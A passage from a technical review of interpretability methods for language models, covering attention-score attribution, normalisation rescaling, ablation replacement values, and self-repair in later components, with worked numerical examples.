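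Another of their prompts is a question about whether a banana is yellow. Features on "banana" feed into a feature for plausible properties if the colour in the prompt is yellow, and into one for discordant statements if it is red. One set of heads carried the link in the yellow case and another in the red case, depending on whether the colour in the query matched the fruit in the key. Differences in the features on "banana" did not explain the change. When the researchers replaced "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads, the first set attended less to "banana", the second attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". An ablation with frozen attention patterns could show that "banana" affects either target feature, but not that the colour determines which one.

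Other methods split the scores into different units:

- *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) uses covariances to find small subspaces in which queries and keys match. It recovers known features in specially trained attention heads, and then studies heads that select items by category and features that bind related items together.
- *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) decomposes the query and key matrices themselves. Pairs of the resulting pieces describe what a head can match in general, and inputs show which pairs are active on a particular text.
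- *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) also works with the weights. Before interpreting a head, it checks that the simplified weights still produce nearly the same attention pattern.
- *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces attention layers with many simpler heads, called Lorsa heads. Some of them share a QK circuit, which makes it doubtful whether researchers can understand each one separately.

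Readers can use Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* to generate graphs for Qwen3-1.7B without writing code. The graphs include Lorsa heads and list the query and key features that contribute most to each head's attention.

### From scores to attention weights

Attributing an attention score to its sources does not fully explain the attention weight, because the softmax makes each position's weight depend on the scores of all positions. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the weights unchanged, and a large contribution to a score that is already high changes them very little. For example, two sources might each add 4 to one position's score while the only other position has a score of 0. Each source accounts for half of the score, but removing one lowers the weight only from 0.9997 to 0.98. Removing both lowers it to 0.5. Kamath and colleagues recognise this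 limitation and still have to inspect the scores of competing positions by hand.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) deals with the softmax by taking its derivative. If $y_j$ is the part of $u_j$ that lies along a chosen output direction, the effect of a small change in a score on the output in that direction is

$$
\frac{\partial}{\partial s_{ij}} \sum_k A_{ik}\,y_k = A_{ij}\Big(y_j - \sum_k A_{ik}\,y_k\Big)
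$$

A score therefore matters most when the head already gives the position some weight and the position's value differs from the head's current output. In the original two-position example, the derivative is 0.88 × (1 − 0.88) ≈ 0.105. Using this derivative, we estimate that lowering the score by 2 reduces the output by 0.21, but the true reduction is 0.38. With a score of 8, the derivative is almost zero, so the estimated reduction from removing the entire score is 0.003, while the true reduction is 0.5.

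*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, ACC++, that recomputes the softmax. For a head attending from one token to another, ACC++ splits each earlier component's output along the directions to which the head's QK matrix responds, and estimates how much each piece contributes to the attention weight. It then removes pieces from the head's input one at a time, starting with those estimated to contribute most, and recalculates the weight after each removal until it falls below a threshold. This ablation measures direct effects on the later head's attention weight, because everything else stays fixed.

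They tested ACC++ on three simple language tasks in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. One was indirect object identification, in which the model completes a sentence like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" with "Alice". On that task in Gemma-2 2B, the traced circuits contained 87 components on average, compared with 688 for an earlier version that replaced the softmax with a linear stand-in. ACC++ also defines the pieces more narrowly, so the reduction can't be attributed entirely to the different handling of the softmax.

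The signals that controlled attention varied with the prompt. In GPT-2 small, they depended on the order of the names. When the researchers translated the task into other languages, the models reused many of the same components but often with different signals. Averaging over prompts could therefore hide why a particular head attended to a particular token.

Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, trace credit backwards through the entire model without intervening on it. At each attention head, their method, UNPACK, follows the queries, keys and values separately, then does the same for the components that supplied them. They evaluated it only on indirect object identification, in GPT-2 small and five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In GPT-2 small, versions that followed all three inputs gave the correct name the most credit on 51% to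 97% of prompts, compared with at most 21% for versions that followed only the keys.

The method can also start from a later head instead of the final prediction. Used this way, it recovered three connections already known from path patching. For instance, heads that record the previous token ranked among the top contributors to the keys of induction heads. But the researchers looked for each connection in the input where they expected it, and they acknowledge that finding important contributors without such a hypothesis remains an open problem.

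UNPACK also doesn't measure how much of an effect passes through each input, because Chen and colleagues assign one third of the credit each to queries, keys and values. Their causal check has a related weakness. They scored each component by its influence on later heads' attention scores through the keys, then removed it from the input of every later attention layer and measured how much worse the Pythia models predicted ordinary text. Among components in the same layer, the average rank correlation between score and damage ranged from 0.72 to 0.86. But removing a component from a layer's input also removes it from the values, so some of the damage may not come from changes in where the heads attended. Repeating the removal with attention patterns frozen would measure that part of the damage.

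## Effects that pass through normalisation

Ablating a source can change what a later component reads even if that component uses nothing the source wrote, because each sublayer first divides its input by a number that depends on the whole residual vector. Researchers can freeze this number, as they do attention patterns, and whether they do so can change the size or even the sign of a measured effect.

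### How one component rescales the others

The formula for LayerNorm is

$$
\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\,G + b, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i-\mu)^2 + \epsilon}
$$

Here $G$ again holds the learned scales, $b$ holds learned offsets, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. RMSNorm is the same without $\mu$ and $b$. Researchers can merge the subtraction of the mean, the scales and the offsets into the weights of neighbouring layers without changing what the model computes. They can't do this with the division because $\sigma$ depends on the input, as Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*.

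Suppose the source contributes the vector $c$ to the stream $x$. Zeroing the source changes the squared length of the stream to

$$
\lVert x-c\rVert^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2 - 2\,x\cdot c + \lVert c\rVert^2
$$

The RMSNorm denominator is essentially the length of the stream divided by $\sqrt{d}$, so subtracting $c$ from $x$ leaves it unchanged only if $2\,x\cdot c = \lVert c\rVert^2$. Otherwise, the next normalisation at that token position divides by a different number and rescales everything it passes on, including contributions from components unrelated to the source. The same is true of LayerNorm after subtracting the means of $x$ and $c$.

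For example, take a residual vector (3, 4) and a target that reads only the first coordinate after RMSNorm. The learned scales are 1, and $\epsilon$ is small enough to ignore.

| What the ablation removes | Remaining stream | Recomputed denominator | Target, denominator recomputed | Target, denominator frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (3, 4) | 3.54 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| (0, 4) | (3, 0) | 2.12 | 1.41 | 0.85 |
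| (1.5, 2) | (1.5, 2) | 1.77 | 0.85 | 0.42 |

In the second row, the ablated component wrote the whole second coordinate. Removing it raises the target by two thirds, although the component wrote nothing in the direction the target reads. With the denominator frozen, the effect is zero. In the last row, the component wrote half of each coordinate, so removing it halves both the stream and the denominator, and the target doesn't change. With the denominator frozen, the target would fall by half.

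For a target that multiplies its normalised input by weights $w$, the change under RMSNorm has two parts:

$$
\Delta T = -\frac{c\cdot w}{\sigma} + \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}-1\right)\frac{(x-c)\cdot w}{\sigma}
$$

where $\sigma'$ is the denominator after the ablation, and $w$ includes the learned scales. The first part is the direct effect with the denominator frozen. The second is the rescaling of everything else the target reads.

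If the source's contribution is at right angles to the rest of the stream, the rescaling depends only on the contribution's length relative to the stream's. Removing a contribution 10% as long as the stream scales everything else up by 0.5%. The increase is 15% for a contribution 50% as long as the stream and 67% for one 80% as long, as in the second row of the table.

Even a small rescaling can matter if the target receives a large input from other components. Suppose a neuron receives a total input of 10, of which the source supplies 0.02. With the denominator frozen, ablating the source lowers the input by 0.02. If the source makes up 10% of the stream's length, recomputing the denominator increases the remaining 9.98 by 0.5%, or 0.05, so the input rises by 0.03. The source therefore appears to excite the neuron when the denominator is frozen and to inhibit it when the denominator is recomputed.

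The denominator can affect attention patterns too. If an ablation shrinks the denominator enough to scale up a head's query by two thirds, attention scores of 2 and 0 become 3.33 and 0, and the weight on the first position rises from 0.88 to 0.97. An experiment that freezes attention patterns therefore blocks some of the effect of normalisation, even if it recomputes every denominator.

### When to freeze the denominator

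Recomputing the denominator shows what would happen to the target if the model ran without the source, while freezing it shows how much of the target's input came from the source. Suppose a neuron responds to country names, and ablating a component that represents colour makes the neuron respond more strongly. If the increase comes entirely from rescaling, concluding that the neuron uses information about colour would be misleading. But a prediction of the neuron's activation without the colour component should include the increase.

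Freezing also makes direct effects add up, as they do in the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, but they suspect that freezing is also why their replacement model often gets the size of an effect wrong. Recomputed effects generally don't add up. In the first example, removing the first coordinate lowers the target by 0.85 and removing the second raises it by 0.57, but removing both lowers it by 0.85.

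Some sources, however, have their effect through rescaling. *Confidence neurons* are neurons in the last MLP that have large weights and change all the output scores by about the same amount. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, but these neurons also change the length of the stream, so the final Norm step rescales the other contributions. This raises or lowers the model's confidence in its prediction.

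Baroni and colleagues replaced the activation of each of three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium with its average, one neuron at a time. Each replacement made the model's predictions worse, but the same ablations had no effect in a version of the model without LayerNorm. Further training with LayerNorm also weakened the neurons' effect, so removing LayerNorm may not explain the entire difference. Freezing the final denominator in the original model would still have hidden most of these neurons' effect. Neurons in earlier layers could influence later components in the same way, but this experiment did not test that.

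Rescaling can also strengthen the contributions that remain after an ablation, which makes it one source of self-repair.

Researchers who are unsure which answer they need can run both versions. To isolate the rescaling, they can also leave the source in place and divide by the denominator from the ablated run. In the (3, 4) example, this gives 3/2.12 = 1.41, so the whole change in the second row comes from the denominator.

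### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced each $\sigma$ with a constant, its average over many tokens, which made the division linear. Replacing them all at once damaged the models irreparably, so they replaced them one at a time and continued training on OpenWebText between replacements. They started with the Norm steps before the MLPs, then replaced those that feed queries and keys, then those that feed values, and then the final one. To keep training stable, they also penalised variation in the stream's standard deviation between token positions.

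The researchers compared each result with the original model and with a control that had the same number of extra training steps but kept LayerNorm. The table gives the average loss per token (lower is better) on text from The Pile, another large collection, excluding sequences with tokens that never appeared in OpenWebText.

| Model | Extra training steps | Original | Control | Without LayerNorm |
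|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 300 | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 500 | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 600 | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 800 | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

Compared with the control, removing LayerNorm raised the loss by 0.009 to 0.065 on this text and by 0.014 to 0.067 on OpenWebText. Longer training did not eliminate this difference. The largest model without LayerNorm had extremely high losses on three of the 10,000 unfiltered Pile samples, which raised its average loss to 130. Its median loss was 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01.

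These models can be used to check a common shortcut called *direct logit attribution*, which estimates a component's direct effect on an output score, or logit. It divides the component's output by the saved denominator and multiplies the result by the output matrix. Measuring the true direct effect requires subtracting the component from the final stream and recomputing the denominator. Baroni and colleagues compared the two for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, using the score of the correct next token on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens.

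The average error was 49% of the average size of the true effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 66%. In the control, it was 58%. Without LayerNorm it was zero, because the two calculations are then the same. The 49% is one average divided by another, so the estimate for each head was not necessarily wrong by about half. A few heads with large errors could account for much of it.

Some of the error may not affect the model's predictions. Rescaling the residual stream can shift the scores of all tokens by the same amount, which changes the correct token's score but not its probability. Measuring the difference between two tokens' scores would remove this shift.

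A direct effect on a neuron can also differ depending on whether the denominator is frozen or recomputed, because a neuron's input before the nonlinearity, like an output score, is a normalised stream multiplied by a weight vector. The figure of 49% applies only to the output scores of one model, and the error for neurons could be larger or smaller. In early layers, a head may make up more of a shorter stream, so removing it would change the denominator more. But rescaling hardly affects a neuron whose other inputs nearly cancel. Baroni and colleagues didn't test ablations whose effects pass through several Norm steps. Repeating their comparison with neurons as targets would require only the same two calculations at an earlier layer.

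They also tested attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation. When the researchers replaced residual streams on 480 prompts, removing LayerNorm did not make the estimates more accurate. LayerNorm had seemed a likely source of error because its gradient ignores any change along the stream's own direction, as in the last row of the (3, 4) example, but other nonlinear steps, such as attention and the MLPs, were probably the main cause. A researcher who freezes denominators or removes LayerNorm therefore still has to check whether a linear estimate predicts the effect of the real ablation.

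The models without LayerNorm differ from the originals in other ways. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the stream at the first token reaches a length of about 3,600, several times that at other positions. Without LayerNorm, it stays between about 300 and 500, and the model becomes overconfident. An effect measured in one of these models is a useful comparison, but it may differ from the effect in the original model with its denominators frozen.

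### How a growing stream weakens measured effects

The residual stream usually gets longer with depth, so a contribution of fixed size becomes a smaller part of what later layers read. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a short derivation. If $L$ layers each write an independent random vector $v_l$ of length 1, the expected squared length of their sum is

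$$
\mathbb{E}\left[\Big\lVert\sum_{l=1}^{L} v_l\Big\rVert^2\right] = \sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert v_l\rVert^2\right] = L
$$

After $L$ layers, the stream is therefore about $\sqrt{L}$ times as long as each contribution. Each contribution is about half as long as the stream after 4 layers and a tenth as long after 100. Under similar assumptions, *ResiDual* (2023) proves that the normalised inputs to successive layers become more and more alike.

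Real contributions aren't independent, and the stream can grow faster. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that the stream's length in GPT-2 XL increases by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, making it nearly five times as long. An early layer's contribution that was 20% as long as the stream at layer 5 would be about 4% as long as the stream at layer 41. The exceptions reported in the post include the first token and some models in which the stream shrank across some of the layers.

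Later layers can write larger vectors to keep up with the growing stream. Csordás and colleagues point out that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, discourages this, but many training setups exempt the learned scales in the Norm steps, so the model can also increase its outputs through those scales. In GPT-2 XL, the MLP outputs grew about as fast as the stream, as did the attention outputs until around layer 30. In Llama 3.1 70B, the sublayer outputs grew more slowly than the stream. Their relative size dropped around the middle of the model, especially for attention, leaving the late layers' contributions relatively small.

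A weak effect may only mean that the ablation barely changed the stream, as noted earlier for Llama's late layers. Suppose a target outputs its normalised input, so it treats every part of the stream alike. Suppose also that the source writes a vector of length 1 at right angles to the rest of the stream.

| Length of the clean stream | Source's length relative to the stream | Relative change in the target |
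|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The target follows the same rule in both rows. Its relative change is five times smaller in the second row only because the source makes up less of the target's input. Dividing the effect by the source's relative length measures the target's sensitivity more fairly, and gives about 1 in both rows. For a target that didn't depend on the source, the result would be near zero in both.

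The lower value still correctly measures the effect of ablating the source, but it does not show that the target works independently of earlier layers. The length of a source's contribution also does not determine its effect on any one neuron, because a neuron with large weights in the direction of a small contribution can respond strongly to it.

The effect can also vary between tokens even when the source writes the same vector at each. Figliolia and Millidge (2026) explain in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* that normalisation removes the stream's length from each layer's input, so the layer can't adjust its output to match. A vector of length 5 written at right angles to the stream turns it by 27 degrees if the stream has length 10, but by only 3 degrees if the stream has length 100.

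A contribution that points along the stream changes only its length, not its direction. RMSNorm removes this change, apart from the effect of the small constant $\epsilon$, so the contribution doesn't affect anything that reads the stream after normalisation. Csordás and colleagues found that contributions in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B tend to point partly along the stream. This may be another reason why skipping a layer there has so little effect on the layers after it.

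Figliolia and Millidge argue that deep layers contribute less than they could because the stream grows. They built a transformer in which a layer's effect on the stream's direction does not depend on the stream's length. It predicted text better than a standard transformer, with the greatest advantage in the deepest models. In some comparisons, the standard model's stream became as much as 120 times as long as the new model's. These results support their claim that ordinary models waste some of their depth, but better predictions don't show whether the late layers of either model depend on one another.

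*LayerRoPE* (2026) lists several other designs that limit the growth of the residual stream. Some shrink what each layer reads or writes, and others replace the single stream. Attention Residuals, one of the replacements, combines the outputs of earlier layers using softmax weights (*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, 2026). Ablating a layer in such a model could also change the weights on the other layers, so subtracting the layer's contribution from a sum would not capture the whole direct effect.

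### How many inputs a neuron needs

In *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, Knittel and Pfister (2026) freeze the normalisation denominator to study how many earlier components are needed to determine a neuron's activation. They study neurons in MLPs, which they call feedforward networks (FFNs). The earlier components can be any earlier neurons or individual coordinates of the attention layers' outputs before the final output matrix.

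If source $s$ has activation $c_s$ and writes along the vector $u_s$, its relevance to a neuron with input weights $w$ is

$$
R_s = (w\cdot u_s)^2\;\text{Var}\!\left(\frac{c_s}{Z}\right)
$$

where $Z$ is the normalisation denominator. A source scores highly if it writes in a direction the neuron reads and its activation varies a lot between inputs. Knittel and Pfister keep the highest-ranked sources, along with the token and position embeddings, and replace every other source with its average activation $\bar{c}_s$. The neuron's new value before the nonlinearity is

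$$
\tilde{z} = \frac{\sum_{s\,\text{kept}} c_s\,(w\cdot u_s) + \sum_{s\,\text{replaced}} \bar{c}_s\,(w\cdot u_s)}{Z} + b
$$

with $Z$ from the clean run and $b$ now standing for the neuron's bias. The other components don't respond, so the experiment measures the combined direct effect of all the replaced sources.

They tested the four sizes of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-0.5B. With 10% or more of the sources kept, the new values correlated strongly with the original ones. With 5%, the new values still predicted when a neuron would be active. In most layers, an active case ranked above an inactive one more than 90% of the time. The first layer needed as little as 1%, because its neurons depend mainly on the embeddings. When they chose sources at random instead, keeping 25% gave a success rate of only about 70% to 86% in the middle layer of each model.

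A neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Small has about 43,000 sources, so even 5% of them is more than 2,000, but many are inactive on any particular input. When Knittel and Pfister also replaced the activations of all but the top 5% or 15% of earlier neurons in each layer, the results hardly changed.

Freezing the denominator $Z$ makes sense here because each neuron gets its own set of replaced sources and the stream stays intact. But $Z$ is computed from every source, including the replaced ones, so the kept sources alone don't determine the neuron's value. If $Z$ varies much between tokens, recomputing it from the kept sources and the averages could give a worse match. Comparing the frozen and recomputed versions would show how much the result depends on the clean denominator.

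Knittel and Pfister also applied the replacements to every MLP neuron in the model at once, so that errors in one layer could affect the next. Predictions stayed close to the original model's when they kept a moderate share of the sources. As they kept fewer, choosing sources separately for each neuron stopped outperforming keeping the most variable ones. This happened somewhere between 10% and 5% of sources in GPT-2 Small and Medium, at around 15% in GPT-2 Large and XL, and between 25% and 15% in the Qwen model. The larger shares suggest that an approximation that works for one neuron at a time can become less accurate when its errors build up across layers.

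Knittel and Pfister note that their experiments show which sources are sufficient, not which are necessary. A different set might work equally well, and ablating a single source outside the chosen set could still change the neuron's activation.

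## Replacement values, self-repair and redundancy

A researcher who has decided which quantities to freeze can still misread the result of an ablation. The value that replaces the source's output may itself disturb the target. Later components may compensate for the loss, which changes the target in a way that would never happen in a normal run. If another component supplies the same information as the source, the target may not change at all.

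### What each substitute tests

Zero ablation shows how the target behaves when the source adds nothing. Mean ablation shows how much the target depends on the difference between the source's output on this input and its average output. For a target that reads the source linearly with weights $w$, the two changes are

$$
\Delta T_{\text{zero}} = -w\cdot s, \qquad \Delta T_{\text{mean}} = -w\cdot(s-\bar{s})
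$$

where $s$ is the source's clean output and $\bar{s}$ its average. They differ by $w\cdot\bar{s}$, the constant part of the source's input to the target, which only zero ablation removes. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which ablates attention heads in reasoning models, therefore treats a large effect of zero ablation only as evidence that the model needs the head's complete output.

Resample ablation shows how the target responds when the source behaves as if the model were reading another text. McGrath and colleagues stress that mean ablation inserts one average activation, whereas resample ablation averages the effects of many separate activations. With a nonlinear target, the two methods can give completely different results. Suppose a source outputs 9 on half of all inputs and 11 on the other half, and the target computes the distance of that number from 10. Mean ablation inserts 10 and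 changes the target's output from 1 to 0, while resample ablation inserts 9 or 11 and leaves the output at 1.

| Substitute | Value inserted | Target | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean run) | 9 or 11 | 1 | – |
| Zero | 0 | 10 | +9 |
| Mean | 10 | 0 | −1 |
| Resample | 9 or 11 | 1 | 0 |

The target is 1 on every input, whichever of its two values the source outputs, so resampling correctly shows no effect. Zero ablation shows that the target would change if the source left its usual range. Mean ablation also uses a value the source never outputs, 10, and gives the target a value it never has in a normal run.

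Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how replacement values affect the final normalisation in Pythia-160M. They ablated an attention head and looked at the 2% of tokens where it most strongly supported the correct next token. The normalisation denominator shrank on 100% of these tokens under zero ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 90.66% under resample ablation. To limit the resulting rescaling, they advise avoiding zero ablation or freezing the denominator.

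Zero ablation isn't always the harshest choice, however. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) keeps only the components thought to produce a prediction and replaces the others. The prediction survived in 33% of cases when the others were set to zero, but in only 3% when they took values from another input. According to the paper, zeroing also removes the components that oppose the prediction, so a high survival rate is little evidence about the components that remain. Zeroing was harsher in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), where circuits kept an accuracy of 14% to 68% under mean ablation, while zeroing connections left almost none in the larger models. The circuits also seemed to work slightly better on the band of inputs from which the researchers had extracted them. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resample ablation, but in none under mean ablation,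 and it vanished under zero ablation.

Both studies replaced most of a model at once and measured its output. The results should depend less on the substitute when a researcher replaces one source and reads one later component, but the researcher still can't assume that any of these substitutes is the mildest. Repeating the main measurement with a second substitute is an easy check.

### Optimal ablation

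Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a substitute can harm a model's predictions. Through *deletion*, later components lose information about the input. Through *spoofing*, they receive false information, which makes the model treat the input like a different one or puts it in a state that no training input produced. Optimal ablation aims to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible. It uses the constant

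$$
a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{X}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X,a),\, M(X)\big)
$$

where $M(X)$ is the full model's prediction for input $X$, $M_A(X,a)$ is its prediction with component $A$ set to $a$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two. The constant is the same for every input, so it can't carry information about any particular one. Li and Janson find it by gradient descent, starting from the component's average output.

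"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" proves that no substitute chosen independently of the input can have a lower expected loss than the best constant. A random substitute is a mixture of constants, so its expected loss is an average of their losses, and an average can't be lower than the lowest value in it. Zero, mean and resample ablation all choose the substitute independently of the input. Any loss they add beyond that of optimal ablation must come from spoofing, because the optimal constant removes just as much information.

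Li and Janson ablated attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence with the right name. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resample ablation. By this account, spoofing causes most of a typical component's measured effect under all three common methods.

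They also compared the methods with counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's value with its value on a nearly identical prompt that uses different names. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components was closest to that of counterfactual ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.907. The correlation was 0.828 for resample ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

The optimal constant is less clearly the right choice when the outcome is a later component's activation. It minimises the damage to the final prediction, so it can still change a target that the prediction hardly depends on. Later components may also compensate for it especially well. A researcher could instead choose the constant that minimises the average squared change in the target. For the direct effect on a linear target, this is the same as mean ablation. For the target that measures distance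 from 10, the constant would be 9 or 11, which gives no change. The result would be a lower bound on the target's change without information from the source, rather than a typical change.

### Ablating the wrong part of an attention head

Before choosing a replacement value, a researcher has to check that the ablation replaces the intended component. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that appeared to ablate one attention head but changed parts of all the heads in its layer.

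GPT-2's code places the outputs of a layer's heads side by side in one vector and multiplies it by a single matrix, the output projection. Each head has its own slice of the vector before the multiplication, but every coordinate of the result can contain contributions from all heads. To ablate a head, the researcher has to zero its slice before the projection, but the faulty code zeroed the same-numbered slice of the result.

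Suppose a layer has two heads that output the numbers 3 and 1. The projection turns the first into the vector (3, 3) and the second into (1, −1), so the layer adds (4, 2) to the residual stream. Removing the first head would leave (1, −1). Zeroing the first coordinate after the projection instead gives (0, 2), which still contains part of the first head's output and has lost part of the second's.

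Huang compared the two methods in GPT-2 small on a copying task. The model reads four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. For each of the 144 heads, Huang measured how much ablation lowered the log-probability of the correct word. The two methods' results had a correlation of only 0.057, and they shared none of their five most important heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative, the correlation was 0.001, and the methods again shared no top heads. The same mistake would ruin a measurement on a later component, because the disturbance reaching the target wouldn't correspond to the source.

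Huang's code includes tests that catch this error. They check that the intervention zeroes only the requested slice of the projection's input and that removing the intervention restores the original output exactly. Huang also proposes three controls:

- Use a continuous measure. GPT-2 small got 0% of a set of arithmetic problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy further, but the log-probability of the answer could still fall. A later feature that is inactive in the clean run presents the same difficulty, and a researcher can solve it by reading the feature's value before the threshold.
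- Choose the important heads on one half of the examples, and measure their effects on the other half.
- Compare the chosen heads with many random sets of the same size, including sets drawn from the same layers.

With the corrected method, ablating one of the top five heads lowered the log-probability by an average of 0.412 in the held-out half. The average drop was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers, and none of 1,000 random sets matched the top five. However, these top heads also mattered for arithmetic, and a larger second run gave little evidence that they were specific to copying (p = 0.274). Huang used only zero ablation and acknowledges that an unfamiliar activation may explain part of the effect.

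### Self-repair in earlier experiments

Even when the replacement value is well chosen and inserted in the right place, later components can compensate for the ablation and hide the source component's role. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect and measured how common it was across 1,209 factual prompts.

"The Hydra Effect" (McGrath et al., 2023) ablates each layer of a 32-layer model from the Chinchilla family in turn, replacing the layer's output with outputs from other prompts. For every later attention layer and MLP, it compares the direct effect on the score of the model's top token in the clean and ablated runs. The sum of these changes is the *compensatory effect*.

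In the earlier example, attention layer 20 compensated for the ablation of attention layer 18. Many late MLPs, which normally lowered the top token's score, lowered it less after the ablation. McGrath and colleagues conclude that layers are loosely coupled, so that an ablation affects only a few later layers. Csordás and colleagues studied other models and compared layers' whole contributions instead of their support for one token. They found that skipping an early layer changed the contributions of many later layers.

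Around the middle of the model, compensation restored about 70% of the lost score. It was incomplete on average at every layer after the thirteenth. When layer 23 was ablated, a linear fit on the lost direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation, and nearly all of the compensation came from MLPs. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training. Dropout, which researchers had suspected of teaching models to compensate, therefore can't be the only cause.

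Rushing and Nanda later tested single attention heads on ordinary text, using models from the Pythia and GPT-2 families and Llama-7B. They define self-repair as

$$
\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}
$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's score and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect on it. If a head adds 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

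For many heads in later layers, ablation led to self-repair on the tokens where the head mattered most. The repair was usually incomplete, and it varied so much between tokens that averaging hid most of the detail. On some tokens, later changes overcompensated for the ablation, and the model's score for the correct token rose. Some heads had sizeable direct effects with no clear relation to the change in score.

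Part of the repair came from normalisation. Rushing and Nanda estimate this part at about 30% of a head's direct effect, although they sometimes call the figure a share of the repair. They divided the repair due to normalisation by the direct effect and limited the result to between 0 and 100%, and they describe the estimate as an indication rather than a precise measurement. If the total repair were 60% of a head's direct effect, a figure of 30% would mean that normalisation accounted for half of the repair.

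Another part of the self-repair came from neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output and stop doing so when the head is ablated. Rushing and Nanda call this *anti-erasure*. A few neurons often accounted for much of it. In Llama-7B, the most important neuron repaired at least 10% of one head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens tested. But the important neurons differed between texts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens. Averaging one neuron's response over many texts could therefore hide its role in repair.

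### When a large change is compensation

Self-repair can make a target look as if it builds on a source when it actually compensates for a drop in the source's output. Suppose a source outputs 4, a relay outputs half the source's value, and a backup outputs 5 minus the source's value. In the clean run, the relay outputs 2 and the backup outputs 1. When a researcher zeroes the source, the relay outputs 0 and the backup outputs 5. The backup's output changes by 4 and the relay's by only 2, although only the relay passes on the source's signal.

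The backup depends on the source in that a strong source keeps the backup's output low. But a large change alone doesn't show that a target normally uses the source's information. The direction of the change helps distinguish the two cases. The relay lost output it had derived from the source, while the backup began to write more of what the source had been writing.

A well-studied case is indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, where three heads copy the correct name to the output and eight backup heads can take over. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* removes the three main heads, the backups' direct contribution to the score gap between the right and wrong names rises from 0.57 to 1.68, and the gap itself falls only from 2.57 to 2.29.

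To test whether the backups' response preserves the gap, the paper removes the main heads and holds the backups at their clean outputs. The gap then shrinks by a further 0.57. The same test works for any later component that changes strongly. If holding that component at its clean output makes the model's output worse, its change was compensation.

Rushing and Nanda offer a speculative explanation for why backups might exist. A model may contain several heads that can do the same job, such as copying a name. The first one to run does the job and writes a signal that it is complete, which keeps the later ones inactive. If a researcher ablates the first head, the signal is missing, so a later head does the job instead. Rushing and Nanda also suspect that some self-repair is merely a side effect of putting the model in an unfamiliar state.

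### Tests on newer models

A single ablation can't show whether a target compensates only when the source is severely disrupted or responds to the source all the time. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tried to find out by changing the source gradually. They used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. These models are newer than those in the Hydra experiments, though all four date from 2024.

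The models judged whether statements were true or false. Ahmad and colleagues paired each true statement with a false one that differed in a single detail. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict, and used these as the source. They then moved the source's activation between its values on the two statements, and described its position by the *dose*

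$$
\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}
$$

where $v$ is the inserted activation, $m$ is the midpoint of the two natural values, and $\Delta$ is the value on the partner statement minus the clean value. A dose of 1 leaves the clean value, 0 gives the midpoint, and −1 gives the partner's value.

Suppose the source's activation is 4 on one statement and 2 on its partner. Replacing the 4 with zero gives a dose of −3 and moves the activation twice as far from its clean value as a full swap would. Replacing it with an average of 3.5 gives a dose of 0.5 and moves it a quarter as far. The same type of ablation can therefore be a strong intervention on one prompt and a weak one on another.

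For later neurons and other single directions in the model's weights, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much each contributed to the verdict at several doses. Between −1 and 1, the contribution of direction $r$ was close to a straight line:

$$
E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda
$$

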